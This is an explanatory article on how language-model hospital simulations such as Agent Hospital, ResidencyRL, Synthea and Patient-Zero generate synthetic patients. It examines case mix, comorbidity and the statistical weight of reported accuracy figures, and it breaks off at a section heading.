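# How realistic are the synthetic patients in language-model hospital simulations?

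## How simulated hospitals make their patients, and what realism means

A simulated hospital is a computer program in which AI systems act out medical consultations. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play most of the parts. One model, the patient agent, answers questions as a patient based on a written record. Another, the doctor agent, asks the questions, orders tests, makes a diagnosis and often proposes treatment. Researchers use these simulations to test doctor agents without putting anyone at risk, and increasingly to train them.

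In *Large Language Models as Agents in the Clinic*, Miao, Mehandru and colleagues (2023) made an early case for testing language models in simulated clinics. They thought exam questions with fixed answers were too narrow a test for software that talks to people and influences decisions. They based their proposal on the traffic simulations in which Waymo tests its self-driving cars and the practical exams in which medical students take histories and examine patients.

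A simulated hospital has only the patients its designers put there, whereas a real hospital's patients arrive in particular proportions, with particular combinations of illness, and vary in how well they describe their symptoms. How closely the simulated patients resemble real ones affects what a doctor agent can learn from them and what its score means.

### One encounter, step by step

Later projects still use the design of *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024), which starts from a medical case with a known diagnosis. A language model sorts the case into a structured file, a person checks the file, and the program divides its contents among four agents. The patient agent gets the history and symptoms, a "measurement agent" gets the examination findings and test results, and a moderator gets the correct diagnosis. The doctor agent gets little more than its task. It has 20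 turns to question the patient and order tests before it must give a diagnosis, and the moderator then decides whether that diagnosis matches the one on file.

An example from *ResidencyRL*, a Google DeepMind training system (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026), shows how much can depend on the hidden record. The patient is Wendi, a 33-year-old office administrator with swollen lips. Her record lists lisinopril, a blood pressure drug she started two weeks ago, and includes an instruction to withhold the drug's name unless the doctor asks for it. In the published transcript, the doctor agent first rules out trouble with breathing and swallowing. It learns that she takes "a blood pressure pill", asks which one, and correctly concludes that lisinopril caused the swelling. It sends her to emergency care and recommends stopping the drug.

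Another language model, which can see the hidden record, then grades the encounter. Diagnosis counts for two ninths of the main score and management for three ninths. History-taking, communication, documentation and style make up the rest, and the grader deducts points for serious errors. During training, reinforcement learning uses these scores to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

A doctor agent may order a test that the original patient never had. Some simulators then return a normal result, which *ClinVerse* (2026) criticises as inflexible. Others have a language model invent a result that fits the case.

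### Where the patients come from

Designers draw on four sources for the hidden records:

- **Disease descriptions.** A language model takes reference material about a disease and writes a patient who has it, as in the simulated hospital Agent Hospital.
- **Published population statistics.** A program draws each patient's age, sex and illnesses at random, using census tables and published disease rates.
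- **Exam cases.** Designers turn the short patient stories in exam questions into records, often starting from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.
- **Real records.** Designers take hospital records without names or other identifying details, for instance from MIMIC-IV, a large database from one Boston hospital.

Many systems combine these methods. For example, Liévin and colleagues take patients' ages and ethnic groups from US statistics, and their clinical findings from an existing database of diseases and symptoms. A language model writes the rest.

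Using real records does not guarantee a realistic set of patients. *DischargeBench* (2026), which tests how well language models explain hospital discharge to patients, uses MIMIC-IV records but takes 20 cases from each of 16 disease groups, so uncommon groups count as much as common ones.

Hindsight is also a problem, because hospital staff write a discharge summary after they know the diagnosis, and that knowledge can shape which symptoms they mention. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, prepared two versions of 1,053 emergency admissions. One contained the triage record and the patient's earlier medical history, which is roughly what staff knew on arrival. The other was a summary of the kind that benchmark builders use, which a language model wrote from the later notes. Four language models, choosing the diagnosis from 50 categories, were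 right 25.4% of the time with the arrival version and 39.7% with the summary. Deleting the names of diagnoses from both versions did not change the gap. Hindsight may not explain all of it, since MIMIC-IV has no record of what patients told the emergency doctor at the bedside, and some of the extra symptoms in the summaries may have come up there. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight.

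### The vocabulary of realism

In a clinic that sees 1,000 adults in a month, the case mix is the share of each disease, severity and type of patient among them. It might include 200 chest infections, most of them mild, and two heart attacks. Prevalence is how common one disease is in a stated population. If 100 of the 1,000 adults have diabetes, its prevalence in this clinic is 10%. Coverage is whether a kind of patient appears at all. A simulator with no pregnant patients has no coverage of pregnancy, even if its other numbers are accurate. Comorbidity means two or more diseases in the same patient, such as diabetes with high blood pressure.

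A simulator can get the frequency of each disease right and still get comorbidity, how often diseases occur together, wrong. Suppose 10% of the clinic's 1,000 patients have diabetes and 30% have high blood pressure. These are marginal distributions, which give how often each attribute occurs regardless of the others. How many patients have both depends on the joint distribution. If the two diseases were unrelated, about 30 patients would have both (10% of 30%). In reality they tend to occur together, so the true figure might be 60.

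*Generating Synthetic Electronic Health Record Data* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared seven published generators of synthetic records with a deliberately simple one that assigned each disease at random, at its rate in real intensive-care records, and ignored connections between diseases. The simple generator matched the prevalence of individual diseases better than any of the seven. But in the real records, the odds of high blood pressure were about 3.4 times as high for patients with diabetes as for patients without it. In the simple generator's output, the ratio was 1.0, meaning the two diseases were unrelated.

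Realism also has two levels. A generated patient has record-level realism if the record, read alone, looks like that of a possible real patient. A 58-year-old man with diabetes, raised blood sugar and a prescription for metformin easily meets this standard. Population-level realism means that the whole set of patients has the distributions of a real population. A set of a thousand such men would lack it, even though each record is plausible.

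Plausible individual charts are little evidence that the cohort as a whole is realistic. In *Synthetic Hospital*, Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) asked ten physicians to tell real charts from synthetic ones. The physicians were right 53% of the time, about what guessing would give. This is decent evidence that the individual charts are plausible, although it rests on only ten charts, and Park and colleagues state that it does not concern the make-up of the cohort. Good results for the cohort are also little evidence that individual charts are realistic. In *Synthetic but Not Realistic*, Kuo, Gallego and Jorm (2026) object that researchers judge synthetic records mostly by statistical similarity and predictive performance, which can leave clinical validity unexamined.

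### Realistic enough for what?

The review *Synthetic data in health care* reports no agreed standard for validating synthetic health data. According to the review, such data should be either comparable to real data or useful for their intended purpose. These criteria are quite different, and simulated hospitals have at least three purposes.

A doctor agent that practices on simulated patients needs to meet rare and dangerous diseases often enough to learn from them. *ResidencyRL* has roughly 57,000 scenarios and samples presenting complaints evenly across 81 conditions, which would give each condition about 700 scenarios. If the scenarios followed natural proportions instead, a disease that accounts for one visit in 10,000 would appear in only about six. Liévin and colleagues argue that agents trained only on common presentations may be unprepared for unusual ones, where a wrong diagnosis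 does the most harm.

Cases used for testing, by contrast, have to separate good agents from bad ones. Suppose two doctor agents both get every easy case right, but one gets 80% of hard cases right and the other 40%. In a clinic where 5% of cases are hard, their overall scores would be 99% and 97%. A test of 200 such patients would separate them by about four cases, which chance could easily hide. If half the cases were hard, the scores would be 90% and 70%, and the gap would be about 40 cases. The second test distinguishes the agents better, even though its mix of cases is unlike the clinic's.

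The same score can't show how well an agent will do in a particular clinic without accounting for that clinic's mix of cases, because overall accuracy weights each kind of case by its share of the patients. The weaker agent scores 70% on the hard test but would score 97% in the clinic, with no change in its ability. A test can also overstate an agent's accuracy when it consists of textbook cases and the clinic's patients are old, have several diseases each and describe them vaguely.

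So designers have a good argument for not copying epidemiology. Park and colleagues write of their own benchmark, "our primary concern is whether individual records constitute plausible, clinically coherent test cases", and they acknowledge that their case mix comes from exam questions. Self-driving research offers some support, since its simulations are used partly to find critical situations that ordinary traffic seldom produces. Liévin and colleagues add that reinforcement learning has worked in fields such as robot control even with imperfect simulations. It is also unclear which epidemiology a general-purpose simulator should copy, since a Boston intensive care unit has little in common with a village practice.

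*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical agents, takes the opposite view and predicts that the agents ready for real use will be those trained in environments that resemble the real world. The survey does not establish this, and the evidence from *ResidencyRL* does not settle the question either. Its trained agent also improved on *AgentClinic* and other tests outside its training, but *AgentClinic* is itself a simulation, and Liévin and colleagues say that studies with real patients are still necessary.

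For practice and testing, the designers' argument seems right about prevalence. It is weaker on coverage, because rebalancing can't help an agent with a kind of patient it never meets. The designers still treat population statistics as relevant. *ResidencyRL* matches the US population in age, ethnicity and place of residence, but not in disease.

### Synthea, the statistical benchmark

Synthea, a free program that generates synthetic US patient records, is older than the language-model systems and was explicitly designed to be realistic at the population level. It was originally developed by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. According to MITRE's *Synthea Synthetic Data Overview*, the program first creates individuals whose race, sex and age fit the census figures for a region. It then simulates each life separately, from birth to death or the present day, using "disease modules",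 which are flow charts with probabilities on the arrows. In a simple module for ear infections, a child has a chance of infection that depends on age. An infection leads to a visit, which has some chance of ending in an antibiotic or a painkiller. MITRE's developers took the probabilities from published disease rates and the treatments from clinical guidelines. The first version covered ten common reasons for seeing a primary care doctor and ten serious chronic conditions.

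In the most detailed check, *The validity of synthetic clinical data* (2019), Chen, Chun and colleagues compared about 1.2 million synthetic residents of Massachusetts with public statistics for the state or, for high blood pressure, the whole country.

| Measure | Synthea | Real figure |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 51% | 51.6% |
| Aged 65 or over | 16.3% | 13.8% |
| Adults with high blood pressure | 30.9% | 33.4% |
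| Adults with obesity | 62.6% | 23.3% |
| Screened for colorectal cancer, among those eligible | 68.7% | 77.3% |
| Died within 30 days of admission for a flare-up of chronic lung disease | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Complications after hip or knee replacement | 0% | 2.9% |
| Blood pressure under control, among patients with hypertension | 0% | 74.5% |

Synthea comes close on demographics and the prevalence of high blood pressure, but does badly on obesity and on what happens to people after treatment. Some of the samples are small. Only 207 synthetic patients had a joint replaced, though at the real rate about six of them should have had complications. The result for blood pressure control can't be due to chance, because not one of more than 241,000 patients had the condition under control. The 2019 study attributes such failures to modules that follow care guidelines and leave out the ways actual care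 departs from them. These figures describe the synthetic population available in 2018, and the software has changed since.

Later checks fit the same pattern. A comparison by the health-data research network OHDSI (2024) found that Synthea's sex ratio for California was very close to the real one, as were its birth years, except in the oldest group. Synthea is less accurate on combinations of diseases. In the generator comparison by Chen, Wu and colleagues, diabetes multiplied the odds of high blood pressure by about 36 in Synthea's records, compared with 3.4 in the real ones. Some mismatch was to be expected, because Synthea simulates a general population and the real records came from intensive care, but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. *Analyzing Medical Research Results Based on Synthetic Data* reports that Synthea's developers had already found errors for type 2 diabetes,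 including wrong ages at diagnosis and wrong rates of comorbidity.

Synthea models symptoms in less detail than care. *NLICE* (2024), a project that extended Synthea for work on diagnosis, notes that a synthetic patient who contracts a disease may show every symptom listed for that disease. Such patients are poor preparation for diagnosing real ones, who often show only some of the symptoms. Synthea's records also consist of codes for diagnoses, tests and drugs, without any narrative, so a designer still needs a language model to make the patient talk.

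## Agent Hospital: patients written from a disease encyclopedia

Researchers at Tsinghua University built Agent Hospital, probably the best known of the simulated hospitals. Agents trained in it now assist doctors in real clinics. *Agent Hospital* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2024) began with eight respiratory diseases, and its third version, from January 2025, covers 339 diseases in 32 departments. Language models play all the patients, nurses and doctors. A patient falls ill, goes through triage, registration, consultation and tests, receives a diagnosis and treatment, and later reports on the recovery.

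### From a disease to a patient

The paper's worked example is a patient with shingles, a painful rash that appears when the chickenpox virus reactivates years after the first infection. The program starts with the disease, and a language model given reference facts about shingles then writes a patient who has it. The model writes the patient's age and sex, medical history, symptoms and test reports, in that order. Another model, the quality-control agent, checks the finished record against the reference facts.

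In a real population the order is the other way round, since people already have an age, a sex and a medical history when shingles strikes. Starting from the disease is not a mistake in itself, because the probability of meeting a given kind of patient can be split up in either order:

P(disease, person, symptoms) = P(disease) × P(person | disease) × P(symptoms | disease, person)

Here "person" stands for age, sex and medical history, and the vertical bar means "given". If all three factors on the right were accurate, the simulated patients would have the same distributions as a real population. The designers set the first factor when they decide how many patients to create for each disease. The language model sets the other two by writing plausible details. An encyclopedia article can state that shingles is more common in old age, but is unlikely to give the share of 70-year-olds with shingles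 who also have diabetes or kidney disease.

The quality-control agent can't correct this, because it reads one record at a time and can judge only whether that record is realistic. The check may also narrow the range of patients. Some people with shingles have the pain without the rash, and a model that compares records with a standard description could reject records of such patients as errors.

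A sample record from the paper's first version shows why a check is still worth having. Kenneth Morgan, a 42-year-old man with diabetes and chronic lung disease, is on file as having acute nasopharyngitis (the common cold), graded "severe". But he has a high fever, difficulty breathing and a complete loss of smell and taste. His CT scan shows ground-glass opacities (hazy patches) in both lungs, and his nucleic acid test is positive for SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. Any doctor would diagnose COVID-19, which was one of the eight diagnoses on offer. But a doctor agent that chose it would have been marked wrong, because only the disease on file counted as correct.

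The record's phrase about ground-glass opacities also appears, nearly word for word, in the team's reference entry for COVID-19. The first version required a third of all colds to be severe, which is unrealistic. Textbooks rarely describe severe colds, so the language model may have borrowed from COVID-19, the most similar disease that can be severe. One published record isn't enough to tell how common such errors were, and the third version's quality-control agent might well have caught this one.

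### Where the diseases came from

Li and colleagues created the list of departments by having GPT-4, an OpenAI model, sort MedQA's test questions by specialty. They took diseases from a list of common ones on the Chinese medical website DXY and had GPT-4 add more. The facts about each disease came from the health encyclopedia of the Chinese search company Baidu. The 339 diseases average about eleven per department.

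These choices determined what the simulation covers. The departments reflect the topics of American medical exams, and the diseases are those a Chinese website lists as common, so together they don't match any particular country's hospitals. Because every patient starts from a disease, none are healthy but worried, and none have symptoms that remain unexplained. Real outpatient clinics see many such people, but the simulation gives agents no practice at concluding that nothing is wrong.

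The use of MedQA's test questions also matters for the paper's main claim that agents trained on simulated patients do better on MedQA. The designers chose what the agents would practise by looking at which subjects the test questions covered, although sorting the questions by subject doesn't reveal their answers.

### How many of each

Agent Hospital does not report sampling diseases by prevalence, and it does not compare the patients' ages, sexes or comorbidities with those of any real population. The third version of the paper gives each department 20,000 training patients and 200 test patients, regardless of how busy that department would be in a real hospital.

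The first version's appendix tabulates the full case mix, which is almost perfectly even across eight diseases. Of 10,000 training patients, 1,253 had a common cold, 1,251 had asthma and 1,250 had COVID-19. The other five diseases had between 1,248 and 1,250 patients each. Severity was split just as evenly, with 417 of the colds mild, 418 moderate and 418 severe. The team called this "a balanced training dataset" and gave reproducibility as the reason for keeping it fixed.

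An even spread of diseases has the same advantage for practice as in *ResidencyRL*, but the agent can't learn from its patients which diseases are common. That knowledge matters when two diseases look alike.

Li and colleagues argue that a simulation lets its designers control the distribution of patients, and they plan to use this control for fairness. The first version of the paper had already listed a mix of diseases that changes over time as future work. A designer can indeed ask for 500 elderly women with heart disease and get 500 records with those labels, which no real hospital could promise. But to match a population, the designer also needs to know the right numbers, and the paper doesn't give them. The language model also fills in many details that the labels don't specify. If it gives the 500 women the symptoms typical of men, the records will be unrealistic even though the group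 is the right size. *Patient-Zero* (2025), by an overlapping team, later made alignment with real-world distributions an explicit aim.

### How the agent learns

Under the training method, MedAgent-Zero, the agent improves by accumulating notes and consulting them. The language model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, stay fixed.

The agent kept two kinds of notes. One was a store of cases it had solved, along with its reasoning. The other was a store of rules drawn from errors. When the agent got a patient wrong, it was shown the correct answer and wrote a general principle that would have avoided the mistake. In the first version, the agent then tried the same patient again using the new rule, and the rule entered the store only if the answer was now correct. For each new patient, the program searched both stores for the most similar entries and added the top three from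 each to the agent's instructions.

The agent also picks its diagnosis from a list of candidates. This is much easier than real diagnosis, where doctors don't get a list that is certain to contain the answer. With the first version's eight diseases, random guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time.

The method's main attraction is that no human has to label anything, because each patient's disease is known from the start. This also makes the patients' realism important. Whatever the generator writes is treated as the truth, so the agent's notes will include the generator's mistakes.

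In a case study from the first version, the agent seems to have learned something true about the simulation that would mislead it in a clinic. The patient had a two-week history of dry cough, dry mouth and throat discomfort, and without any notes the agent got the diagnosis wrong. It then retrieved a rule stating that "acute nasopharyngitis" had been the wrong answer for a similar patient, whose symptoms fitted chronic bronchitis better. It also retrieved three similar cases, all of them chronic bronchitis. It answered chronic bronchitis and was marked correct. But chronic bronchitis is usually defined as a cough that brings up phlegm for at least three months a year, two years in a row, and this patient's cough was dry and had lasted only two weeks.

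### Results inside the simulation

In the third version, training raised the agents' diagnostic accuracy on the 200 test patients per department from 76.98% to 95.31%, and their accuracy in choosing suitable tests from 66.14% to 98.76%. Diagnosis improved far more than average for some diseases. The agent correctly diagnosed 9% of patients with rheumatic heart disease, in which rheumatic fever scars the heart valves, before training and 82% after.

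Chance can't explain these large gains, but it is less clear what they measure, because the same generator wrote the training and test patients. It used the same encyclopedia articles for both sets and the same model to fill in the details, so when the agent searches its store for cases similar to a new test patient, it finds very close matches. The accuracy figures can't show whether the jump for rheumatic heart disease came from the agent getting better at recognising the disease, learning how this generator describes it, or learning which name on the candidate list goes with that description.

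Patients from a different source would help separate these explanations. In *MedEvoEval*, Zhang (2026) tested a similar method on 700 outpatient cases made from MedQA questions. The doctor agent, based on Qwen-Turbo, wrote rules from its successes and failures and retrieved the three most relevant at each decision. It went through the same 500 cases three times, keeping its rules between rounds, and then saw 200 new cases.

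| Cases and notes | Diagnoses exactly right |
|---|---|
| 500 practice cases, no notes | 9.2% |
| Same cases, first round with notes | 13.6% |
| Same cases, third round | 34.2% |
| 200 new cases, no notes | 26.0% |
| 200 new cases, with notes from practice | 29.5% |

Accuracy more than tripled on cases the agent had already seen. On new cases, it got seven more patients right out of 200, a gain that was not statistically significant. With the notes, the agent also needed about one fewer step per new case, and a combined score of quality and cost improved. The new cases came from the same exam as the practice cases, so this was a fairly easy test of transfer.

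Zhang's experiment shows that this way of learning can greatly improve performance on familiar material with little improvement elsewhere, which is a good reason not to treat the 95.31% as a forecast for real patients. It doesn't show that MedAgent-Zero fails to generalise, because it used a fairly weak model and only 500 practice cases, compared with Agent Hospital's 20,000 per department.

### The claim of transfer to the real world

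Li and colleagues also tested the trained agents outside their simulation, on 1,273 MedQA questions. In the first version of the paper, they called this a "real-world evaluation". Tsinghua AIR, the institute behind the project, also described the method as "validated against real-world datasets" in its announcement, *AIR Creates a Virtual Hospital, Enabling AI Doctors to Self-Evolve* (2024). The questions are real in that the team didn't generate them, but they are short written cases with four possible answers and involve no patients.

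With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the underlying model, the third version reports these scores:

| Method | Score | Correct answers out of 1,273 |
|---|---|---|
| MedAgent-Zero | 92.22% | 1,174 |
| Best rival method | 91.52% | 1,165 |
| GPT-4o alone | 88.22% | 1,123 |

The lead over the best competing method is 0.7 percentage points, or nine questions. A score of 92% on 1,273 questions has a standard error of about 0.75 points, so a fresh set of similar questions could easily move it by 1.5 points in either direction. The 95% margin of error for the gap between two such scores is about 2.1 points if the two methods make unrelated errors.

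That margin is somewhat too strict, because both methods answered the same questions and probably got many of the same ones wrong. The test should therefore depend on how many questions only one method got right. A nine-question lead would be statistically significant only if there were fewer than about 20 such questions. Each method got roughly 100 questions wrong, so nearly all their errors would have to be on the same questions. That is possible but would be surprising, so the lead is best treated as a tie.

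The improvement over GPT-4o alone, 51 questions or four percentage points, is more reliable. It is well outside the margin of error, so something in the method helps with exam questions.

It isn't clear that the exam results are due to the simulated patients, because the agents also studied. Outside their working hours in the simulation, they answered multiple-choice questions that a language model had made from medical texts, and their correct answers were stored separately. Answering these questions is much more like taking the exam than treating patients is. In the first version, the texts were about five million tokens (word fragments) from a medical news site and four million from the Merck Manuals, a standard medical reference. When the team prepared agents for MedQA, they took the solved examples from these texts and only the rules derived from errors from the simulated patients, reasoning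 that medical documents match reality well.

The first version also measured the two contributions separately, on 72 questions. GPT-4 alone got 62 right, compared with 66 when given the examples from medical texts, 65 with the rules from simulated patients, and 67 with both. The simulated patients probably helped, but they added only one correct answer when the agent already had the texts.

The rules also had an erratic effect. With the texts in place, adding rules from 2,000 simulated patients left the score at 66. The score then fell to 64 with 4,000 patients and rose to 65 with 6,000 and 67 with 8,000. Li and colleagues suggest that the patients added between 2,000 and 4,000 may have had a different distribution from the exam questions, in which case the mix of cases would have directly affected the score. Chance is a simpler explanation for a change of two questions.

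### Where the 93% comes from

The last of those scores, 67 out of 72 (93.06%), has become the most widely repeated fact about Agent Hospital. It is a score on multiple-choice questions about respiratory disease from MedQA. The simulation covered only respiratory diseases at the time, so the team used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to select the related questions, and it found 72.

The score is also rather imprecise because the test has so few questions. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 85% to 97%, and it beat the best rival method by a single question. The team chose 8,000 patients because that number put the score above every rival. They also tried different numbers of retrieved notes, and they mention no separate set of questions for making these choices. Picking the best of several settings on the test questions tends to inflate a score.

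Later accounts misreport the 93.06% figure. The review *Artificial intelligence in Chinese healthcare* describes it as diagnostic accuracy on China's medical licensing exam, which gets both the country and the kind of measurement wrong. A nursing website's article, *AI Agent Doctors Score 93% in Diagnostics at China's Virtual Hospital*, adds in its headline that the agents are surpassing humans. That comparison probably comes from the first version of the paper, which set the 93.06% beside a figure of about 87% for human experts. But the human figure was for MedQA generally, not for these 72 questions, and it falls within the confidence interval for the 93.06%. The Ukrainian technology site ITC.ua still gave 93.06% as the accuracy on MedQA as a whole in *Китай запустив першу у світі ШІ‑лікарню, яка працює повністю автономно*, an article on the project's status in March 2026.

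### Real patients since then

Real patients have now used the system. Tsinghua University launched an internal test version of its "Zijing AI Doctor" in November 2024. Wei (2026) reports in *Tsinghua's AI healthcare system test bridges hope and caution amid global scrutiny* that by February 2026 trials were under way in six hospitals in Beijing and two in Guangxi, and the developers had opened them to the general public. One user, an 80-year-old woman, typed in her symptoms at home and received a preliminary assessment before her hospital visit.

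The most detailed figures come from Beijing Tsinghua Changgung Hospital. Beijing Daily (2026), in *已开设26个科室，清华AI医院越来越“聪明”*, reported that more than 40 doctors there were using AI assistants, which listen to a consultation and propose notes, tests, diagnoses and treatments. One neurologist had used an assistant with more than 1,400 real patients. The doctors worked 30% more efficiently, and after an assistant had handled 200 cases with its doctor, the doctor accepted over 90% of its suggestions. Doctors make every final decision, and the project's leader said the system was still in targeted testing.

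The acceptance rate is encouraging, but it doesn't measure diagnostic accuracy. A doctor who sees a suggestion before deciding may be swayed by it. The assistants also keep learning each doctor's reasoning and habits, so they may partly be getting better at predicting what that doctor would have written anyway. Measuring accuracy would require comparing the suggestions with diagnoses that other doctors reached independently, or with what later turned out to be wrong with the patients. The public accounts of these trials contain no such comparison.

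The make-up of the simulated patients still matters because, according to Beijing Daily, the assistants that doctors now use started as agents trained on these patients. In October, Ma (2026) reported in *多智能体协同生态系统将构建医生分身智能体* that Tairex, a company that grew out of the Tsinghua institute, has 54 AI doctors and several million simulated patients with more than 10,000 diseases. That is about 30 times as many diseases as in the January 2025 paper, if both sources define a disease in the same way. Tairex generates the patients from medical guidelines and literature, without reusing real records, and its agents score above 96% on MedQA. Ma doesn't say how common each disease is among the patients, and the only result from real clinics is again the 30% gain in efficiency.

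A *Nature Medicine* study with real patients is about a different Tsinghua project. NDTV's *China Just Let AI Run An Eye Clinic. Here's What Happened* describes a clinic whose AI learned from nearly 27,000 eye images, so its results are not evidence about simulated patients. The clinic's staff were slow to adopt the AI. After five months, they were using it in only 41 of 1,113 examinations, though use rose to 23% once the researchers had made the system faster and less laborious.

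*Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a more direct test, which Agent Hospital lacks. The researchers recruited 20 real patients, aged from their 20s to their 80s, who consulted the agent online about their illnesses. They reported that a high proportion of its diagnoses exactly matched the known ones. Twenty patients are too few for a precise estimate. If 18 of the 20 diagnoses were right, the true accuracy could be from about 70% to 97%. Hospitals already use the Tsinghua assistants on thousands of patients, so a much larger test of the same kind should be possible.

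## Patient-Zero and SynthAgent: patients sampled from published statistics

Agent Hospital lets a language model decide what kind of person has each disease. *Patient-Zero*, from the same institute at Tsinghua, uses ordinary code for part of that decision, drawing each patient's age, sex, income and habits at random in fixed proportions. The proportions come from general medical knowledge and statistics, so *Patient-Zero* uses no real patient records. For one group of patients, *SynthAgent* (Aghaee, Asgarian and Jeon, 2026) also draws which illnesses occur together.

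### Code first, then the language model

*Patient-Zero* builds a record in four stages:

1. A language model condenses reference material on one disease into an outline, which covers the typical symptoms at each level of severity and the findings that would not fit.
2. Code draws the patient's attributes, including age group, sex, ethnicity, income, place of residence, smoking, drinking, diet, exercise and a manner of speaking, such as reserved or verbose.
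3. The language model writes a medical history and symptoms to fit the attributes and the outline.
4. It then writes the examination and test results.

A checking model compares each new section with the patient's attributes, the earlier sections and medical guidelines. If the section contradicts any of them, the model sends it back for rewriting, up to three times.

Population statistics come in at the second stage. In simplified form, the sampling formula is:

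P(attributes | disease) ∝ P(age | disease) × P(sex | disease) × … × P(diet | disease) × V

Each P on the right is a prior, a proportion that the designers set in advance. V is 1 if the combination is possible and 0 if it isn't. The code discards impossible combinations, such as a pregnant man, and draws again. The formula uses ∝ ("is proportional to") because the remaining probabilities have to be scaled up after these discards.

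*PatientZero Generator*, another developer's version of the system for psychiatric patients, has a template for social anxiety disorder with priors of 5% for being elderly, 55% for being female and 25% for having a severe form. Multiplying these gives about seven elderly women with severe social anxiety per 1,000 patients, which is correct only if severity is unrelated to age or sex. When a disease has no specific figure for an attribute, the program uses a general one. For example, people with schizophrenia smoke far more than average, but the simulated ones would smoke at the general rate unless someone had entered a figure for schizophrenia.

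The Tsinghua team generated 60,000 records covering 98 diseases in six specialties, an average of about 600 per disease. In an early version of the paper, the team created 10,000 patients for each specialty, an even split like Agent Hospital's. The designers therefore still decide how many patients have a disease, even though they use priors to describe who has it.

Language models tend to skew patients' race and sex when they choose these attributes themselves. Drawing the attributes in code avoids this if the probabilities are right, and it also seems to improve the records. When the team switched off the controlled sampling, an automated consistency score fell from 95.9% to 86.3%, and the records became more repetitive.

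### Testing the sampler against its own numbers

The team checked the distributions by comparing 200 generated patients with 2,000 random draws from the system's own priors. They ran a chi-square test on each of nine attributes: age group, sex, ethnicity, income, place of residence, smoking, alcohol, exercise and diet. Disease was not included. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the observed one if the patients followed the priors. Researchers usually call a mismatch significant when p is below 0.05. The lowest of the nine p-values was 0.31, and the combined value was 0.86, so the team found no significant deviation.

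This mainly shows that the sampler works. Suppose 15% of some population smokes, and a designer enters 25% by mistake. The code would then generate about 25% smokers, which matches the prior but is ten points too high. To catch the mistake, the designer would have to compare the patients with figures that weren't used to generate them.

Comparing the finished records with the priors still has some use, because it can reveal errors introduced during generation. The language model may fail to reflect an attribute in the record, and discarding impossible patients can shift the proportions. If code drew sex evenly and made 10% of each sex pregnant, it would have to discard the half of the pregnant patients who were men. Pregnancy would then fall to about 5% of the remaining patients, and men would fall from 50% to 47%.

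Even as a check on the sampler, a high p-value doesn't show that two distributions are equal. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* lists this inference as a common mistake and explains that the data may be unable to distinguish between many competing hypotheses. With 200 patients, if the prior for smokers were 20% but the generator produced 25%, the test would miss the error more than half the time. In the actual sample, 17.0% of the patients were Hispanic, compared with 14.3% in the priors. A generator whose long-run share was anywhere from about 12% to 23% could easily have produced that result.

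The team anticipated this objection and reported how large the mismatches were. On average, 3.5% of patients would have to change category for an attribute to match its prior exactly. With only 200 patients, even a perfect sampler would be off by about that much, so there is no sign of a fault in the code.

It is also unclear which real population the priors describe. The ethnic categories are American, including "African American", but the knowledge of diseases comes largely from Chinese sources. The paper's main text rightly cautions that the results "should not be interpreted as full equivalence to real-world clinical populations" and that the synthetic patients may lack rare anomalies and complex comorbidities. The appendix overstates the evidence by calling the combined p-value strong evidence of a match with the real-world population.

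### Same totals, different patients

All nine tests concern marginal distributions, which describe one variable at a time, so they can't detect when diseases occur together at the wrong rate. Suppose two diseases each affect 10% of a real population, and 4% of people have both. If code draws the diseases independently, each will still affect about 10% of the synthetic patients, but only about 1% (10% of 10%) will have both.

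| Patients with | Independent drawing | Real overlap of 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Both diseases | 10 | 40 |
| Only the first | 90 | 60 |
| Only the second | 90 | 60 |
| Neither | 810 | 840 |

Each disease has 100 patients in both columns, so comparing the rates of either disease alone would show no difference between the populations. But a doctor who diagnosed the first disease would also find the second in 10% of these patients in the simulated population, compared with 40% in the other. The simulated population also has more sick people, 190 compared with 160.

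Rules against impossible combinations don't solve this. *Patient-Zero*'s comorbidity rules can exclude two diagnoses that never occur together, but they can't add the 30 missing patients with a common combination. To add them, the designers would need to know how often each pair of diseases overlaps, and 98 diseases make 4,753 pairs.

*Generation and evaluation of synthetic patient data* (Goncalves, Ray and colleagues, 2020) used the records of 169,801 people with breast cancer to measure how much correlation between attributes is lost when each is drawn independently. On the study's scale, where zero is a perfect match to the real correlations, independent drawing scored 8.94 with 40 variables per patient. The best method, which learned from the real records with decision trees, scored 0.14. However, the methods that reproduced the data best also made it easier to infer private details about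 real patients. *Patient-Zero* avoids this privacy risk by using no patient records, but it also gives up the most direct source of information about which attributes go together.

The language model may restore some of these connections when it writes the history, since its training text includes a great deal about which illnesses occur together, but it is unlikely to get all of them right. In *A Case Study Exploring the Current Landscape of Synthetic Medical Record Generation* (2025), commercial language models generated records with 10, 15 and 20 features. The records were reasonably close to real data at about ten features and much worse beyond that, as the models captured some correlations and missed others.

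The Tsinghua team did test some joint patterns, on 5,000 generated patients:

| Condition | Lower-risk group | Higher-risk group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 3.71% (young or not obese) | 23.64% (old and obese) | 6.37 |
| Lung disease | 12.24% (young smokers) | 46.11% (old smokers) | 3.77 |
| Fatty liver or poor liver function | 6.78% (lean non-drinkers) | 61.69% (obese drinkers) | 9.10 |

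All three differences are in the right direction, so the patients are clearly more realistic than patients with unrelated attributes would be. But the paper gives no figures from real patients to compare the ratios with, and a generator can get the direction of a difference right but its size badly wrong, as Synthea did with diabetes and high blood pressure.

The rates for high blood pressure look too low. About a third of US adults have it, according to the national figure that researchers used to check Synthea, but even the old and obese patients in *Patient-Zero* have it less often. This may be because the analysis counted only the disease each patient was created to have, which would leave out a stroke patient who also had high blood pressure. None of the three patterns shows how often two of the 98 diseases occur in the same patient.

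### Setting comorbidity directly

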